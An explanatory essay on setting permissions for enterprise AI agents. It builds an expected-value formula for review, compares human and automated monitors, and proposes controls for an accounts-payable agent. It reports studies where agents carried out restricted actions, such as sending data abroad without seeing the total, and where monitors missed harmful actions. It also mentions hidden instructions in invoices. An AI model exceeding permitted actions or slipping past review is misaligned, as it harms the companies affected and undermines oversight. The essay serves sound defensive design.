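OpenAI's ranking has no low-risk class. It is useful for deciding where data may go, but it doesn't cover other kinds of damage. For example, deleting the supplier ledger would count as medium risk if only trusted colleagues could see the result.

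### A rule for the value of an action

A simple formula puts these considerations together. The expected net value of permitting one action is:

V = (1 − f)b − c − (1 − d)ph

Here b is the benefit of the action, f is the false-denial rate, and c is the cost of reviewing the action. p is the chance that the action is harmful, h is the size of the harm, and d is the share of harmful actions that the review catches. The first term is the benefit left after wrongful refusals, and the last is the expected harm from actions that the review misses.

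A closed setting has a value of zero, since the agent does nothing and the work is done in the usual way or not at all. The benefit b should therefore include only what the agent adds. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national agencies, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. If a conventional program could match invoices to orders as well as the agent, b would be close to zero and even a small risk would be hard to justify.

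Suppose an action is worth $2, a harmful one costs $50,000, and the review never blocks a legitimate action. Human review costs $0.50 and catches 13.6% of harmful actions, while automated review costs $0.02 and catches 89%, the rates from Anthropic's experiment with coding commands. The other figures are illustrative. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the expected harm is $5 per action before any review, so automated review gives:

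V = 2 − 0.02 − (0.11 × 5) = $1.43

| Setting | V if 1 in 10,000 is harmful | V if 1 in 100,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | $0 | $0 |
| No review | −$3.00 | $1.50 |
| Human review | −$2.82 | $1.07 |
| Automated review | $1.43 | $1.93 |

At the higher risk, the company should refuse the action unless it has automated review. At the lower risk, allowing the action is better than refusing it, with or without review. But human review is worse than no review, because it costs 50 cents and prevents about 7 cents of expected harm.

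With these figures, human review isn't the best choice at any level of risk. It beats no review only when the expected harm exceeds about $3.68 per action, but its value turns negative at about $1.74, beyond which refusing the action is better. Human review becomes worthwhile when the action is worth more or people catch more of the harmful actions. At the higher risk in the table, people would have to catch over 70% of harmful actions, and automated review would have to catch just over 60%.

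### Why the catch rates may not carry over

Anthropic measured both rates on shell commands that were dangerous whatever the user had asked for. But a fraudulent payment usually looks like an ordinary one, and to recognise it a reviewer has to know the purchase order, the supplier's usual account and the current approval limit. Claude Code's reviewing model doesn't receive tool results, so it couldn't read the notice that lowered the limit in Zhao and Lin's example. At the 19% catch rate that Ji and colleagues found for vague permissions, automated review at the higher risk would be worth −$2.07.

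Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's earlier figures for the same reviewer as 0.4% false denials and 17% misses, which would give about $1.12. Whether automated review is the right choice under the formula therefore depends on which test's error rates are used.

People may also review office requests better than commands. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, which covered email, documents and procurement, reviewers whose display spelled out the consequence rejected 75.8% of unsafe requests and 14.2% of legitimate ones, taking about 33 seconds per decision. If that time costs $0.50, human review at the higher risk is worth about one cent. With the short description, it loses about $1.16, even after allowing for the quicker decisions. People who see only one unsafe request in 10,000 will almost certainly catch a smaller share than those volunteers did.

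Hossain and colleagues also tested their tracing software as an automated check. It caught 89.2% of violations, almost the same as auto mode, and it raised an alert or was inconclusive on 5.8% of harmless actions. But when parts of the activity record were missing, its catch rate for violations that built up over several steps fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. Many companies have such gaps in their records, and the lower rate is only just above the 60% the example requires.

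The chance of harm also varies with the data. Zhao and Lin ran six models on tasks in which a company record determined whether an action was allowed. The agents carried out the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the record showed it wasn't allowed, and in 10.3% when the record was missing. Of the 100 improper actions in the second group, 61 came from four privacy tasks. One of these required a running total of data already sent abroad. The agents couldn't see that total, but they went ahead in 26 of 36 runs. Zhao and Lin singled out these four tasks after seeing the results, and they designed the tasks to be difficult, so the percentages don't estimate the risk in daily work. They are still a good reason to use different values of p for invoices and personal data.

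### Where the formula fails

A company can recover from a mistaken ledger entry, and sometimes from a mistaken payment, but it can't make a leaked personnel file secret again. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt banks' formula for expected losses to agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach. They argue that a single number can't set the limits, because money held in reserve can't undo a disclosure and there is no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into dollars or into a breach of regulations.

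Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, also prove that only prevention can keep irreversible harm within a strict limit, however much a company spends on detection and recovery. The proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action. That is true when someone reads a log the next morning, but a person who checks a payment before it goes out can stop it, though not reliably. So the result is a strong argument against relying on monitoring, but a weaker one against relying on approval in advance.

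Expected cost also doesn't show whether a loss could bankrupt the company. One chance in 10,000 of losing $50,000 and one chance in 10 million of losing $50 million both have an expected cost of $5, but only the second loss might be large enough to do so. Losses may also happen at the same time. If a company runs a thousand agents on the same model, one flaw can affect them all on the same day.

Legal duties don't depend on V. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating company agents, checks whether a finance agent follows approval thresholds and the separation of duties, which bars the person who prepares a payment from also approving it. It also checks whether a personnel agent follows privacy restrictions and gives answers that fit the employee's location, role and union status. A company should write such duties as fixed limits and use the formula only for the remaining choices.

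Some harms have no agreed dollar value, such as the loss of trust when colleagues learn that an agent exposed a grievance complaint. Managers can instead calculate how large the harm would have to be to change the decision. With automated review and a risk of 1 in 10,000, V stays positive until h reaches $180,000. If managers can't say with confidence that the harm would be smaller than that, they have a good reason to keep the action closed.

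*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula in which expected harm grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. In its example of a low-stakes agent, the harm per action is a third of the review cost, and the cheapest choice is to review about a fifth of actions. If errors did not spread from one action to the next, the cheapest choice would be to review none. The formula counts harm only from unreviewed actions, so it assumes that reviewers catch everything, which the experiments with people contradict. It also treats each action separately, although an agent often builds on its own earlier mistakes.

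### Settings for an accounts-payable agent

For an agent that handles supplier invoices, a reasonable set of choices might be:

| Action | Worst result before another check | Setting | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | Hidden instructions reach the agent | Allowlist | Only the invoice mailbox |
| Match order | A false match supports a bad payment | Allowlist, with automated review of unclear matches | Orders are read-only |
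| Draft payment | A false draft awaits approval | Allowlist | Account number comes from the supplier record, never from the invoice |
| Send payment | Money leaves the company | Human confirmation | Fixed rules first check the order, account, amount and daily total |
| Change bank details | Later payments go to an attacker | Closed | An employee calls the supplier on a known number |
| Export supplier list | Confidential data leaves permanently | Closed | An employee exports it from the accounting system |

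Human confirmation still makes sense for payments despite the arithmetic above, because the formula doesn't override the separation of duties. OpenAI also advises an independent check before an agent sends funds. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the six agencies likewise want people to oversee high-impact or irreversible actions. The fixed rules should do most of the checking, because they catch a wrong account every time. The person can then approve one weekly batch, with new suppliers and unusual amounts at the top, instead of answering a prompt for every invoice.

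The closed setting causes little disruption in the two rows that use it. Suppliers seldom change banks, so few employees will miss the agent's help, but a single false change can redirect every later payment. The fixed rules would also stop the subscription renewal, so someone with authority to sign would have to handle it.

Microsoft's Payables Agent has a similar division of work. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it monitors a mailbox for invoices, matches them to vendors, suggests account codes and creates draft purchase documents for a person to review. Administrators can leave out individual steps, such as turning a draft into a purchase invoice, and assign permissions to limit which parts of the accounting software the agent can reach.

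### Lowering the cost of strict settings

Before a company enforces a new policy, it can record which requests the policy would have refused. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, documentation for Amazon's agent platform, explains how administrators can run a new policy alongside those already in force. The platform evaluates the new policy on every request without acting on the result, and counts the requests for which the policy would have changed the decision. If that count stays at zero, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. Administrators can then turn enforcement on, and turn it off again if problems appear.

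AWS also lets administrators put all the policies for a connection into this mode at once. This suits a first trial of a closed configuration because it shows their combined effect. However, none of the policies restrict the agent during the trial, so a company shouldn't try this on an agent that can already send payments.

Like replayed records, observation can't show what an agent would do after a refusal. *agent-risk* (2026) tested a method for finding out. It recorded 7,200 runs without blocking, saved the state of the isolated environment before each suspicious step, and then restarted the agent from those points as if a rule had refused the step. The log alone wasn't enough to determine which of two blocking rules was acceptable. With the restarts, the study approved one rule and rejected the other. Full live tests of both rules led to the same decisions, but the restarts used only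 15% as many agent calls.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend starting with observation, then comparing against existing practice, and then enforcing rules, first for actions the company understands well and later for the rest. Their regulation-based test shows why the comparison matters. The fixed rules never allowed a forbidden action, but of the 80 cases that human judges would have allowed, they sent 30 to a person. A closed configuration with those rules would have had a false-denial rate of 37.5%. In the example with the $2 action, that rate alone would cut the benefit to $1.25.

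Removing single functions usually leaves an agent more useful than removing a whole connector. Clinton notes that administrators of Anthropic's office products can do this for each role, for instance by allowing searches but never deletions. In the accounts-payable example, the agent would keep the function that looks up a supplier and lose the one that edits bank details. Limiting the agent to drafts also keeps most of its usefulness, but drafts save nothing if the clerk has to redo the agent's work to check them, and much of the protection is lost if the clerk sends them unread.

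Companies can also give an agent to a few people first and widen its access later. Anthropic does this by default, watching the agent's activity before adding more users. Before each expansion, OpenAI asks companies to list credible failures and abuses and confirm that someone has approved the additional authority.

A small trial gives good estimates of the false-denial rate and the cost of review, because both show up within days. It gives little information about the risk of rare harm. If actions are independent, a company would need about 30,000 consecutive harmless actions to be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. After 300 harmless actions, the risk could still be as high as 1%, and an attacker who notices the agent can raise that risk at any time.
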